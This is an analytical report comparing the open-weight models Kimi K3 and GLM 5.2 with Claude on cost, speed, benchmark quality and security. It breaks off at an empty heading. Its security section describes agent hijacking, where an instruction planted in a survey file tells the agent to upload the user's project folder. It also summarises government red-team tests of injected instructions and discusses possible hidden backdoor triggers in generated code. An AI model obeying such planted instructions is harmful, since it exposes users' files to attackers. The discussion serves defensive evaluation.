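K3 now costs about 21 percent more than the current Sonnet model for the same amount of output. It is still cheaper than the current Opus model, but the gap has narrowed from 59 percent in August to 39 percent. Anthropic charges 10 percent more to process everything in the United States, which brings the Sonnet 5.5 session to $0.82, still less than K3.

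Prices have changed even more among the cheapest models. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request above that length, which would affect the last six requests of the session. The session would still cost less than a third of the $0.37 it would cost with GLM 5.2 at Posit's August prices without the 10 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same basic prices as Haiku 5.5, with a higher threshold of 272,000 tokens. Analysts who want the lowest bill for simple work can now get it from American proprietary models.

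Anthropic's price cuts save users the most when they work without interruption. When Sonnet 5.5 has to store text again after a cache miss, the user pays 25 times the cached price for that text, up from 12.5 times with Sonnet 5. An analyst who often leaves the agent for more than five minutes will save less than the table suggests.

Moonshot has also cut its price. Willison reported in October that the company's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than K3 and the same as Sonnet 5.5. Posit has since added the model. If Moonshot charges a tenth of the input price for cached text, as it does for K3, the session would cost $0.60, which is 19 percent less than with Sonnet 5.5, mainly because their tokenizers differ.

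## Speed: what "almost twice as many tokens per second" means

Posit's claim is about how quickly text appears once a model has started writing. Independent measurements support it for the host that Posit probably used. But a model that writes faster can still take longer to finish, and in two outside tests Kimi K3 took much longer than Claude.

Posit did not say which Claude models it used in its internal testing, which company hosted the new models, how busy the servers were, or how much reasoning each model did. These details can affect the measured speed, which for K3 varies more than tenfold between hosts.

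### Output speed and time to finish

**Time to first token** is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. The host processes the prompt during this time, so a long prompt usually means a longer wait. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the research group Epoch AI found that the wait grows faster than the prompt does. **Output speed** is the number of tokens per second after that point, and it is what Posit measured. **Time to finish** is the whole wait:

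time to finish = time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) ÷ output speed

An agent makes many requests during a task, so the task takes the combined time of those requests plus the time the agent's tools take to run.

Suppose one model writes 50 tokens per second and another writes 100. Both start writing after one second and end with a 500-token answer. The slower model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, so it finishes after 1 + 1,500 ÷ 50 = 31 seconds. The faster model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and finishes after 1 + 3,500 ÷ 100 = 36 seconds.

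How much a model reasons depends partly on a setting, usually called effort. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the wait until the first token of the answer, after any reasoning. Its *Claude Opus 5* page lists a wait of 2.8 seconds at low effort and 22.9 seconds at maximum effort.

The new models' speed advantage is larger when measured in text rather than tokens, because the Claude 5 tokenizer uses about 35 percent more tokens for the same text. At 100 tokens per second, K3 would take 5 seconds to write a 500-token answer. A Claude 5 model would need 675 tokens for the same answer, which would take 13.5 seconds at 50 tokens per second. If "almost twice" means 1.9 times as many tokens, K3 produces about 2.6 times as much text per second as a Claude 5 model. Based on Willison's token counts, the ratio would be closer to 2.4 for Python code and 2.7 for English prose.

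### What sets the output speed

A language model normally writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read all the active parameters from memory. For a single user, the usual limit on speed is therefore memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chips can read from memory per second.

Like K3, GLM 5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. The K3 figures below come from Moonshot AI's model card and configuration file. For GLM 5.2, the total size and expert figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the active parameter count comes from the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the model GLM 5.2 is based on.

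| | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | about 753 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 104 billion | 40 billion |
| Experts per token | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared |
| Data read per token at 4 bits per parameter | 52 gigabytes | 20 gigabytes |

On a machine that reads 10 terabytes per second, these amounts would limit K3 to about 190 tokens per second and GLM 5.2 to 500. If K3 used all its parameters for every token, its limit would be about 7 tokens per second. K3's actual limit is somewhat below 190 because Moonshot keeps the attention layers, the shared experts and some other parts at higher precision than four bits.

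GLM 5.2 would read 40 gigabytes per token at eight bits per parameter instead of four, which would halve its limit to 250 tokens per second. Hosts offer it in both formats. Compression can damage a model, but doesn't always. Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on each host's copy and compares the score with a reference copy's, reports that DeepInfra's four-bit version of GLM 5.2 reaches 73 percent of the reference score and Nebius's reaches 100 percent.

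**Long conversations.** The chips also read stored data about the earlier text. In an ordinary model, this data grows with every token. In K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead. The other 24 still have access to the full text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same split from an independent reading of the released configuration. Moonshot AI claims that the method makes writing up to 6.3 times faster in conversations of a million tokens, but Posit's cap of 250,000 tokens rules out the conversations where the gain is largest. GLM 5.2 instead selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one.

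A small draft model can predict the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass, keeping those before the first wrong one. Each pass over the parameters can then produce several tokens. GLM 5.2 has a draft layer built in. SemiAnalysis reports that in Z.ai's tests, improvements to this layer raised the average number of tokens accepted at a time from 4.56 to 5.47. K3 was released without such a layer, so hosts have to supply their own draft model to get this speedup. Baseten built one for the earlier Kimi K2.5 and reached more than 340 tokens per second.

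Guessing ahead helps less when a machine is busy, because the machine has less spare computing power for checking the guesses. Phala Cloud's *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* reports tests of a compressed GLM 5.2 on eight Nvidia H200 chips. For a single user, guessing ahead raised the speed by 57 percent, from 75 to 118 tokens per second. With 16 requests at once, it raised total output by only 11 percent, from 658 to 733 tokens per second.

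Hosts usually share each machine among many users. The chips can read a parameter once and apply it to many users' tokens, so each token costs less to serve, but different tokens use different experts. If 64 users each wait for one token and the choice of experts is random, a layer of K3 uses about 68 percent of its 896 experts, compared with 2 percent for a single token. Reading more experts makes each step take longer, so each user sees text appear more slowly.

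SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off in its InferenceX benchmark, which simulates coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* gives these results for an AMD chip:

| Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second per chip | Chip rental per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,382 | $0.040 |
| 75 | 5,522 | $0.075 |
| 100 | 3,095 | $0.13 |

Doubling the speed for each user cuts the chip's total output by 70 percent. The loss depends heavily on the hardware. SemiAnalysis found that on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, going from 100 to 150 tokens per second per user reduced total output by only 11 percent.

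### The same model on different hosts

Artificial Analysis regularly sends the same kind of request, with about 10,000 input tokens, to each company that sells a model. The table shows some of its results from autumn 2026, taken from its K3 and GLM 5.2 measurements, *Claude Opus 5 (Xhigh) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and *Claude Sonnet 5 (Non-reasoning, High) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

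| Model | Host | Tokens per second | Compared with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 38 | 0.7 times |
| Kimi K3 | Together AI | 55 | 1.0 times |
| Kimi K3 | Baseten | 96 | 1.8 times |
| Kimi K3 | Fireworks AI | 115 | 2.1 times |
| Kimi K3 | Amazon Bedrock | 133 | 2.5 times |
| Kimi K3 | Inco, fast version | 540 | 10 times |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 82 | 1.5 times |
| GLM 5.2 | Baseten | 128 | 2.4 times |
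| GLM 5.2 | Together AI | 199 | 3.7 times |
| GLM 5.2 | Baseten, fast version | 249 | 4.6 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 54 | 1.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | Anthropic | 67 | 1.2 times |

On Baseten, Posit's host, K3 is 1.8 times as fast as Opus 5 and 1.4 times as fast as Sonnet 5. GLM 5.2 is 2.4 times as fast as Opus 5 and 1.9 times as fast as Sonnet 5. "Almost twice" is a fair summary of these four ratios. If Posit had bought K3 from Moonshot, the model would have been slower than both Claude models at the speed in the table.

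The close match may be partly luck, because speeds change with traffic and software. Baseten's *How we built the new fastest API for GLM-5.2* cites an Artificial Analysis measurement of 601 tokens per second in late July, more than twice the autumn figure for Baseten's fast version. Artificial Analysis's figures for Claude Opus 5 have also risen, from 54 tokens per second to the current 72 to 78, even though it has since started counting the initial wait as part of the output time, which should lower the results. Posit's ratio from August may therefore be out of date.

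On Baseten's standard service, GLM 5.2 is only a third faster than K3, although it has 62 percent fewer active parameters and a built-in draft layer. K3 is 14 times as fast on Inco's fast version as on Moonshot's own servers, with the same weights. The developer determines how much data the chips must read for each token, how text divides into tokens and how much the model tends to reason. The host chooses the chips, the number of users on each machine, the draft model and often the number format. The speed advantage that Posit saw probably comes more from how Baseten and Anthropic run their servers than from the models. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out exactly how much each contributes, because the company does not publish the size of its models.

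Anthropic could also choose to run Claude faster, and sometimes does. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a fast mode for Opus 5 that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed. That would be roughly 135 tokens per second, more than K3 reaches on Baseten. Willison noted that Anthropic charged six times the normal price when it introduced a fast mode for Opus 4.6 in February.

Output speed is also an imperfect guide when choosing a host. Inco's fast version of K3 generates 540 tokens per second and LithosAI's standard version generates 250, but Inco takes 9.4 seconds to begin and LithosAI takes 0.8. For a 500-token answer after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, Artificial Analysis puts the total time at 14.1 seconds for Inco and 10.8 for LithosAI.

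### Why K3 was slow in Latitude's test

Latitude found that K3 took far longer than Claude. On hard bugs with a test suite, the median run took 98 seconds with K3, 20.4 with Opus 4.8 and 15.3 with Sonnet 5. K3 took more than six times as long as Sonnet, which is surprising if it generates more tokens per second than Claude.

The reasoning setting is probably one reason. Latitude ran the original five models at their default settings, then ran K3 in the same harness. K3 defaults to maximum effort, the only level Moonshot AI offered at launch. Sonnet 5 may have reasoned much less, though Latitude does not report its effort level.

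The host was probably slow as well. Latitude does not name it, but the cost per solved task was 5.6 cents, which buys at most about 3,700 output tokens at $15 per million, even if the input were free. Writing 3,700 tokens in 98 seconds is an average of 38 tokens per second, less than half of Baseten's speed and the same as the autumn figure for Moonshot's own service. The match is not proof that Latitude used Moonshot, since the average also includes the waits before each reply and the time spent running tests. But the tests cannot have taken up much of the 98 seconds, because GPT-5.6 Luna finished its whole median run in 9.7 seconds.

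K3 would take about 39 seconds to write 3,700 tokens at Baseten's speed. Sonnet 5 could write only about 1,000 tokens in the 15.3 seconds it took, at the speed Artificial Analysis measured. K3 could therefore stream tokens 1.4 times as fast as Sonnet, as the Baseten figures suggest, and still take more than twice as long on the same bug. This estimate assumes that Latitude's cost figure covers all of K3's reasoning, and it combines an average cost with a median time.

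A second test suggests that a faster host does not solve the problem. Superconductor's *Kimi K3 is the best open-weight model on our custom SWE-Bench* tested coding agents on ten tasks rebuilt from changes to the company's own web application. Superconductor ran K3 on Fireworks, which was faster than Baseten in the autumn measurements. K3 took about 44 minutes per task, the longest of the 30 agents, and Opus 4.8 took roughly half that. GLM 5.2 was the second slowest, about ten minutes faster than K3, while the GPT-5.6 models took less than ten minutes. Fireworks may have been slower in early August, when hosts of K3 on OpenRouter ranged from 22 to 133 tokens per second. Even so, a model that streams quickly but takes twice as long overall is probably writing more or taking more steps.

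Posit said working with the new models had "a qualitatively different feel", which fits these results. Faster output directly benefits an analyst who asks a short question and watches the answer appear, while one who hands over a long task and returns later cares only about when it finishes. Superconductor recommended K3 for work that developers queue up and review later, but advised against it for tasks they want to follow as they happen.

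Lower effort would shorten the wait but reduce quality. Artificial Analysis also measures the average writing time per task in its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests. K3 at low effort takes 6.9 minutes per task on Baseten, while Opus 5 at maximum effort takes 25.4 minutes on Anthropic's servers. But K3 at low effort scores 17 on the index, compared with 44 for Opus 5.

### Competition between hosts and the shortage of chips

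Hosts that sell the same open-weight model can compete on speed, so a customer who finds K3 too slow can switch hosts and keep the model. In the autumn, Artificial Analysis measured 13 companies selling K3, some in several versions, and only three selling Opus 5. Those three took almost the same time per task with Opus 5, 23.5 to 25.4 minutes. For K3 at low effort, times ranged from 3.4 minutes at Nebius to 15.2 minutes at Moonshot.

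Hosts can also sell speed as a separate product. In July, Baseten introduced a fast version of GLM 5.2 that runs on the same type of Nvidia chip as its standard version. The speed comes mainly from dividing the work between chips differently and letting fewer requests share a machine. Because each machine then serves fewer customers, Baseten charges 50 percent more per token. Moonshot likewise sells a version of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is two to three times as fast for twice the price, Willison reports.

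This competition depends on the supply of chips. Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July because it was short of computing capacity. It had not yet released K3's weights, so customers could not switch to another host. Z.ai had similar trouble with GLM 5.2 in June. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026) recorded just 12 to 55 tokens per second on Z.ai's coding service, and one programming task took 43 minutes.

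Moonshot's own service still seemed strained in the autumn. In a later round of tests by Artificial Analysis, 8.8 percent of requests to Moonshot failed, compared with none at Baseten. The first token of an answer took 48 seconds to arrive from Moonshot and 18 seconds from Baseten.

Releasing the weights spreads demand over more companies without increasing the supply of chips. K3 makes the shortage worse because a single copy fills eight of Nvidia's large GB300 chips, which few companies have in quantity. Faster service also requires more chips. On the AMD chip in the InferenceX tests, doubling each user's speed from 50 to 100 tokens per second would take more than three times as many chips for the same traffic. A host that cannot get them has to slow everyone down, turn customers away or limit what each customer can use. Posit did the last of these when it capped K3's context window to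 preserve capacity.

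## Quality: how close the two models come to Claude

K3 saves money over Opus 5 only if it can do the same work. The evidence comes from users' impressions, tests of single skills, and broad benchmarks. K3 does well in all three, especially at coding. GLM 5.2 is further behind Claude, and it can't see plots, which matters more in data analysis than in most programming.

### Impressions at Posit

Based on internal testing, Posit places K3 between Opus 5 and Fable 5, and GLM 5.2 level with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5 for coding. Posit did not describe the tasks or say whether the testers knew which model they were using. It uses the label "vibes-based" for a chart that rates only Claude, GPT and Gemini, but its placings of K3 and GLM 5.2 rest on the same sort of evidence.

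Couch did not explain what he meant by "a bit rougher on the edges". The new models might misread vague requests, lose track of what they are doing in long tasks, write untidy code that works, or use more words than they need. Misreading requests is unlikely to be the problem, because Posit found that some newer open-weight models respond to prompts about as effectively as proprietary ones. Wordiness is a more likely explanation for GLM 5.2. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis, which measured 43,000 output tokens per benchmark task, up from 26,000 for the previous GLM. Some roughness could also come from the host's software, for instance if it garbles a model's tool calls, although Latitude recorded no malformed calls from K3.

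### Reading plots

An agent exploring data repeatedly draws a plot, looks at it and decides what to examine next. K3 can take in the image, but GLM 5.2 has to rely on numbers such as averages and correlations, which can hide patterns. Posit gives the example of exam scores that stay flat as weekly study time increases, then jump once students pass 20 hours. From a correlation coefficient alone, this would look like an ordinary upward trend, but the jump is obvious in a plot. GLM 5.2 could find it by grouping students by hours studied, but only if it had a reason to check.

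Models that accept images can still misread them. In the hardest part of bluffbench, Posit's first benchmark of this skill, models had to plot and interpret well-known data sets that Posit had secretly altered. They often described the expected trend instead of the one in the plot. The best score rose from 9 percent for a model released in March 2025 to about 73 percent for Fable 5 in June 2026. During that period, the small open-weight model Gemma 4 set a record of 39 percent.

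Bluffbench was already close to being too easy, so Posit built bluffbench2 to resemble a real working session. According to Posit, the model works in a generic agent harness with a live R session and first handles a few ordinary requests, such as loading a file and making a table. Posit adds clutter of the kind real harnesses insert, such as a reminder about an empty to-do list. The user then requests a plot that contains a subtle fault. A sensor may have stuck at one value, two columns may have been swapped, or some measurements may be in different units. In one case, a few patients' cholesterol values lie exactly on a line because someone filled in missing data with estimates.

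The model gets a full point if it mentions the fault without prompting, half a point if it does so only after a question such as "what do you see in the plot?", and nothing if it never does.

K3 scored 13.46 percent at its middle reasoning setting. Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for first with 16.35 percent. Posit did not give the number of attempts with these scores, but 52 is the smallest number that fits both, with 7 points for K3 and 8.5 for the leaders. If there were 52 attempts, K3 was 1.5 points behind, equal to one fault mentioned unprompted and another mentioned when asked.

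The gap is too small to show whether K3 or Fable 5 is better, and the result is too imprecise to show that they are equally good. If each attempt counts as either right or wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for K3 runs from about 7 to 25 percent. The result does make it unlikely that K3 is blind to plots the way GLM 5.2 is.

Every model missed most of the faults, but Posit warned against concluding that models are bad at reading plots. When Posit made the faults slightly more obvious, models usually reported them. The benchmark therefore measures fine visual attention more than general skill at data analysis. Models were also less likely to detect a fault when they added a fitted line to the plot, which they sometimes did without being asked.

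By October, Claude had moved well ahead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 42 percent in Posit Assistant, a different harness from the generic one in the earlier test. The harness can affect the score. Posit Assistant had improved the results of three of the four Claude models Posit tried on the original bluffbench. But Sonnet 5.5 also scored 38 and 42 percent in two versions of Claude Code, so most of the improvement probably came from the model. Posit did not retest K3. A better harness might raise its score, but probably not from 13 percent to 42.

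A model that codes well can still be poor at reading plots. In the same October tests, GPT-6.1 Sol solved one more software task than Sonnet 5.5 in Posit Assistant but scored only 17 percent on bluffbench2. Even if GLM 5.2 codes as well as Sonnet 5, an analyst who depends on plots would be considerably worse off switching to it.

### Fixing a bug without tests

Latitude's most striking result for K3 concerns a single bug in an event bus, a component that passes messages between parts of a program. One of the bus's functions should have run a piece of code only once, but ran it twice if a new event arrived while the bus was still handling the previous one. Each model received the bug report and the source code, but no tests and no way to run the program. Latitude then checked each repair with hidden tests.

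Each model had 13 repair attempts. Both GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, succeeded every time, and K3 succeeded 12 times. Claude Sonnet 5 made five successful repairs, Fable 5 made four and Opus 4.8 made three.

According to Latitude, the Claude models usually understood the bug but rewrote too much of the surrounding code. The successful models added a small guard and left the rest of the code unchanged. K3 failed once, also by diagnosing the bug correctly and then attempting too large a fix.

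K3's lead over Sonnet 5 is unlikely to be luck. If the two were equally good at this bug, a gap this large would appear in only about 1 in 90 comparisons. But 13 attempts at one bug are weak evidence about other bugs. Latitude also gave K3 this task because it had separated the models in an earlier round, when all three Claude models did badly, so the comparison would favour almost any new model. On the hard bugs that came with tests, every model, including K3, succeeded in every run.

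### Code that a maintainer would accept

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests for this kind of restraint in a benchmark called FrontierCode. The maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks from their own code, along with criteria for a change they would accept (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). The criteria cover correctness, style, useful tests and whether the model changed only what it needed to. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

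One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output was identical, but a later change to the function could have separated the lines, so the solution failed. Posit may have used "rougher" partly to describe code like this, which works but which a careful colleague would send back, although Claude wrote this example.

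Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2 scored 43.0 percent on the full set of 150 tasks, compared with 44.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 51.8 percent for Opus 4.8. These scores are compatible with Posit's view that GLM 5.2 codes like Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, but Cognition did not include either model in the comparison. Cognition was also promoting GLM 5.2 as a new option in its own product.

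The full set may flatter open-weight models. Cognition's launch results for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model it had tested by then, show it falling further behind as the tasks get harder:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | K2.6's score as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 51.8% | 37% | 71% |
| Hardest 100 | 34.3% | 16% | 47% |
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% | 28% |

Cognition's announcement has no scores for GLM 5.2 on the harder sets. If GLM 5.2 follows the same pattern, it could be a reasonable substitute for Claude on routine changes but a poor one on difficult ones.

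The gaps between proprietary models also widen when the tasks get harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria in October. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7, a proprietary model from xAI, grew from 7 points on the previous version to 17 on the new one. Cognition saw "significant room for improvement" in open models, and even more in Western ones.

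### Moonshot's own results

At K3's launch, Moonshot claimed that the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). Moonshot's published scores support the claims about the two Claude models better than the one about Sol. Moonshot AI's model card reports scores on nine coding benchmarks. K3 beats Opus 4.8 on all nine and Fable 5 on three, but it loses to Sol on two of the nine, including DeepSWE (67.5 to 73.0).

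This selection includes tests where K3 trails:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 (spreadsheets) | 34.8 | 34.7 | 31.6 | 28.1 |
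| OfficeQA Pro (documents as images) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.9 | 41.4 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts), no tools | 84.8 | 88.9 | 80.5 | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge), no tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 49.8 | not given |

K3 is strongest in software and weaker in expert knowledge, where it is 6 points behind Opus 4.8 and 10 behind Fable 5. On charts, it scores between the two Claude models. GLM 5.2 does particularly badly on SWE-Marathon, which suggests it may not come as close to Claude on long projects. Its low score on OfficeQA Pro is less surprising, since all the documents in that test are images.

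K3's lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Anthropic's safety filters sent some of Fable 5's requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 on 35 percent of the tasks. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum effort and often in its own harness, Kimi Code. The harness made little difference on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.3 in a different one.

Moonshot's table does not include Opus 5, so these results cannot confirm Posit's claim that K3 is better than Opus 5. They are consistent with Posit's view that Fable 5 is stronger than K3 overall. In independent testing in July, K3 came within three points of Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index.

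### The objection that open models are tuned to benchmarks

Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, which can raise its score without making it much more useful. This practice is often called "benchmaxxing". Scores can also rise because published questions and answers end up in the training data by accident. In an August discussion of benchmaxxing, Posit wrote that benchmark tasks tend to be tricky and to leave the model working alone, while real requests are often ambiguous. A model can therefore do well on benchmarks but disappoint in real use.

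A developer can also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) criticized Moonshot's launch results and counted 35 benchmarks in them, 24 of which tested vision or work as an agent. None tested how well a model handles long documents or how many tokens it needs to reach an answer, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics.

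Proprietary models have benefited from flawed benchmarks too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported faulty tests and leaked training data in a formerly standard coding benchmark, and examined contamination in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but five months later it estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in that benchmark were also broken. Some tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

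Benchmark tuning matters to a choice between K3 and Claude if Moonshot does more of it than Anthropic does. Posit answered that K3 and GLM 5.2 are exceptions among high-scoring models because its staff also found them well-rounded and intuitive to use, but this again relies on impressions. Tests that the developers are unlikely to have trained for are a better check.

Several of these results support Posit. K3 scored near the top of bluffbench2, a small benchmark that Moonshot had little reason to target, and it did well on Latitude's bug. GLM 5.2 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode, whose tasks Cognition keeps private.

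The evidence outside coding is less favourable. In early results that scaling01 cites, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark for tax work counts an attempt as successful only if it meets 95 percent of the grading criteria. K3 succeeded in none of its attempts, GLM 5.3 in 0.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 10.8 percent. The comparison disadvantages K3 because Sonnet 5.5 is newer and the threshold hides near misses. Still, K3 had scored 71.6 to Fable 5's 71.8 on CorpFin v2, a finance benchmark in Moonshot's table, so a good score on a familiar finance test evidently does not mean a model can complete a professional task in a related field.

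Posit's reply is therefore convincing for coding but much less so for specialist work. This weakness matters less for an analyst who knows the subject and checks the results than for one who hands a whole tax return to the model.

### The gap in December 2026

Researchers often measure the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by how long ago a proprietary model first performed as well as the best open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this gap on 3 December using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

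Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available proprietary model to reach that level, 93 days earlier, so Raschka put the gap at about three months. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The gap at release was only 52 days if release is dated to 23 October, when Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could use the model through Moonshot's own service.

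Measuring the gap between models in time can hide a large difference in ability. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, yet Raschka's method put it almost three months further behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

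The choice of index matters just as much. For K3 in July, scaling01 calculated a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis chooses how much each benchmark counts, and tests of agents and short coding problems made up 58 percent of its index. Epoch AI instead estimates one capability value for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that together they best predict all the scores:

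expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope describes how sharply scores rise with capability. On this scale, scaling01's preliminary estimate was 155.5 for K3 and 160 for Fable 5, with uncertainty ranges that just overlapped. K3's strength in coding and agent work helps it more on the Artificial Analysis index, while its weak mathematics lowers its score on Epoch AI's. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

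By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, which means a proprietary model had reached the same score by late April, before Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Posit places K3 between Opus 5 and Fable 5, which looks generous by that measure, though less so for the coding that makes up much of an analyst's work with an agent.

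## Chinese origin: security, distillation claims and US policy

Running K3 and GLM 5.2 on Baseten's servers keeps prompts away from Moonshot and Z.ai, but it does not change how the two developers trained the models. The models could still write insecure code, obey instructions hidden in a data file or give slanted answers. Hosting them on Baseten also does not resolve questions about how Moonshot built K3 or whether the US government will let US companies keep using Moonshot's models.

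Two government assessments from July 2026 give the most direct evidence on the models themselves. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, much as Baseten does, so its results do not depend on Z.ai's service. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then jointly tested K3, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattacks. Less is therefore known about how safely K3 works as an agent than about GLM-5.2, although K3 is the stronger model.

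### Flaws and hidden behaviour in generated code

A developer could train a model to write vulnerable code, or to misbehave only in rare circumstances, such as when a file mentions a particular organisation. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading 2.8 trillion parameters, and testers will find it only if they happen to set it off. Neither government assessment tested for hidden triggers or counted the security flaws in the code the models wrote. Nobody has proved or ruled out that either model was trained this way.

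Any developer could do this, including an American one. Open weights offer some protection, because outsiders can test them without the developer knowing, and the developer cannot alter a copy that a host has downloaded.

Ordinary coding mistakes are better documented. In CAISI's PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI keeps the benchmark private, so developers are unlikely to have trained on it. GLM 5.2 passed 41.7 percent of the tests, compared with 60.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0 percent for GPT-5.5. GLM 5.2 was closer to Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 75.3 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 percent.

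On its own software benchmark, CAISI also found GLM 5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, one of the two models Posit had likened it to for coding. An analyst is more likely to lose rows in a faulty merge than to encounter sabotage. Reading the code and checking the row counts helps against both.

### Hostile instructions in the data

In **agent hijacking**, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an answer in a downloaded survey might contain an instruction to upload the user's project folder to a website, and the model may treat it as a request from the user. Posit Assistant runs code in a live R or Python session, so a hijacked model could send files to an attacker even if Posit and Baseten store nothing. This is probably the most serious security concern for a data analyst.

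CAISI tested GLM 5.2 in a simulated office where the agent used tools to work with emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers planted hostile instructions in all three, with four malicious goals. They started from 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best on each model for each combination of location and goal, and measured how often it succeeded in new scenarios. None of the attacks hijacked GLM 5.2.

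An automated system then invented new attacks and refined them against each model, with one goal and one place to hide the attack. GLM 5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the US proprietary ones. An attacker who copies a known attack from the internet will therefore probably fail against GLM 5.2, but a persistent attacker has a better chance against it than against Claude.

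The test did not include data files or R sessions, and there is no comparable result for K3. CAISI compared GLM 5.2 with other open-weight models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, and judged GLM 5.2 probably more robust than the others. Moonshot may have made K3 more robust than K2.6, but GLM 5.2's good result does not show that K3 is robust too.

With any model, analysts can keep passwords and unrelated files out of the session, block network access when the work does not need it, and read code that deletes files or contacts a server before letting it run.

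### Political bias

The evidence of political bias concerns an earlier Chinese model family, DeepSeek. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and warned that their censorship and security shortcomings may pose risks to application developers and consumers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how such censorship might get into a model. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to avoid these subjects. It did not list this among Moonshot's activities. The 2026 assessments of GLM 5.2 and K3 did not test for bias.

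This bias should not affect a regression on hospital waiting times, but it could distort a study that uses the model to classify thousands of survey answers about Taiwan or summarise news about Chinese politics. The errors would all be in the same direction, so a larger sample would not cancel them out. A researcher could check for bias by labelling a random subset by hand, or by running the same text through a model from another country and reading the cases where the two disagree.

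### Resistance to misuse

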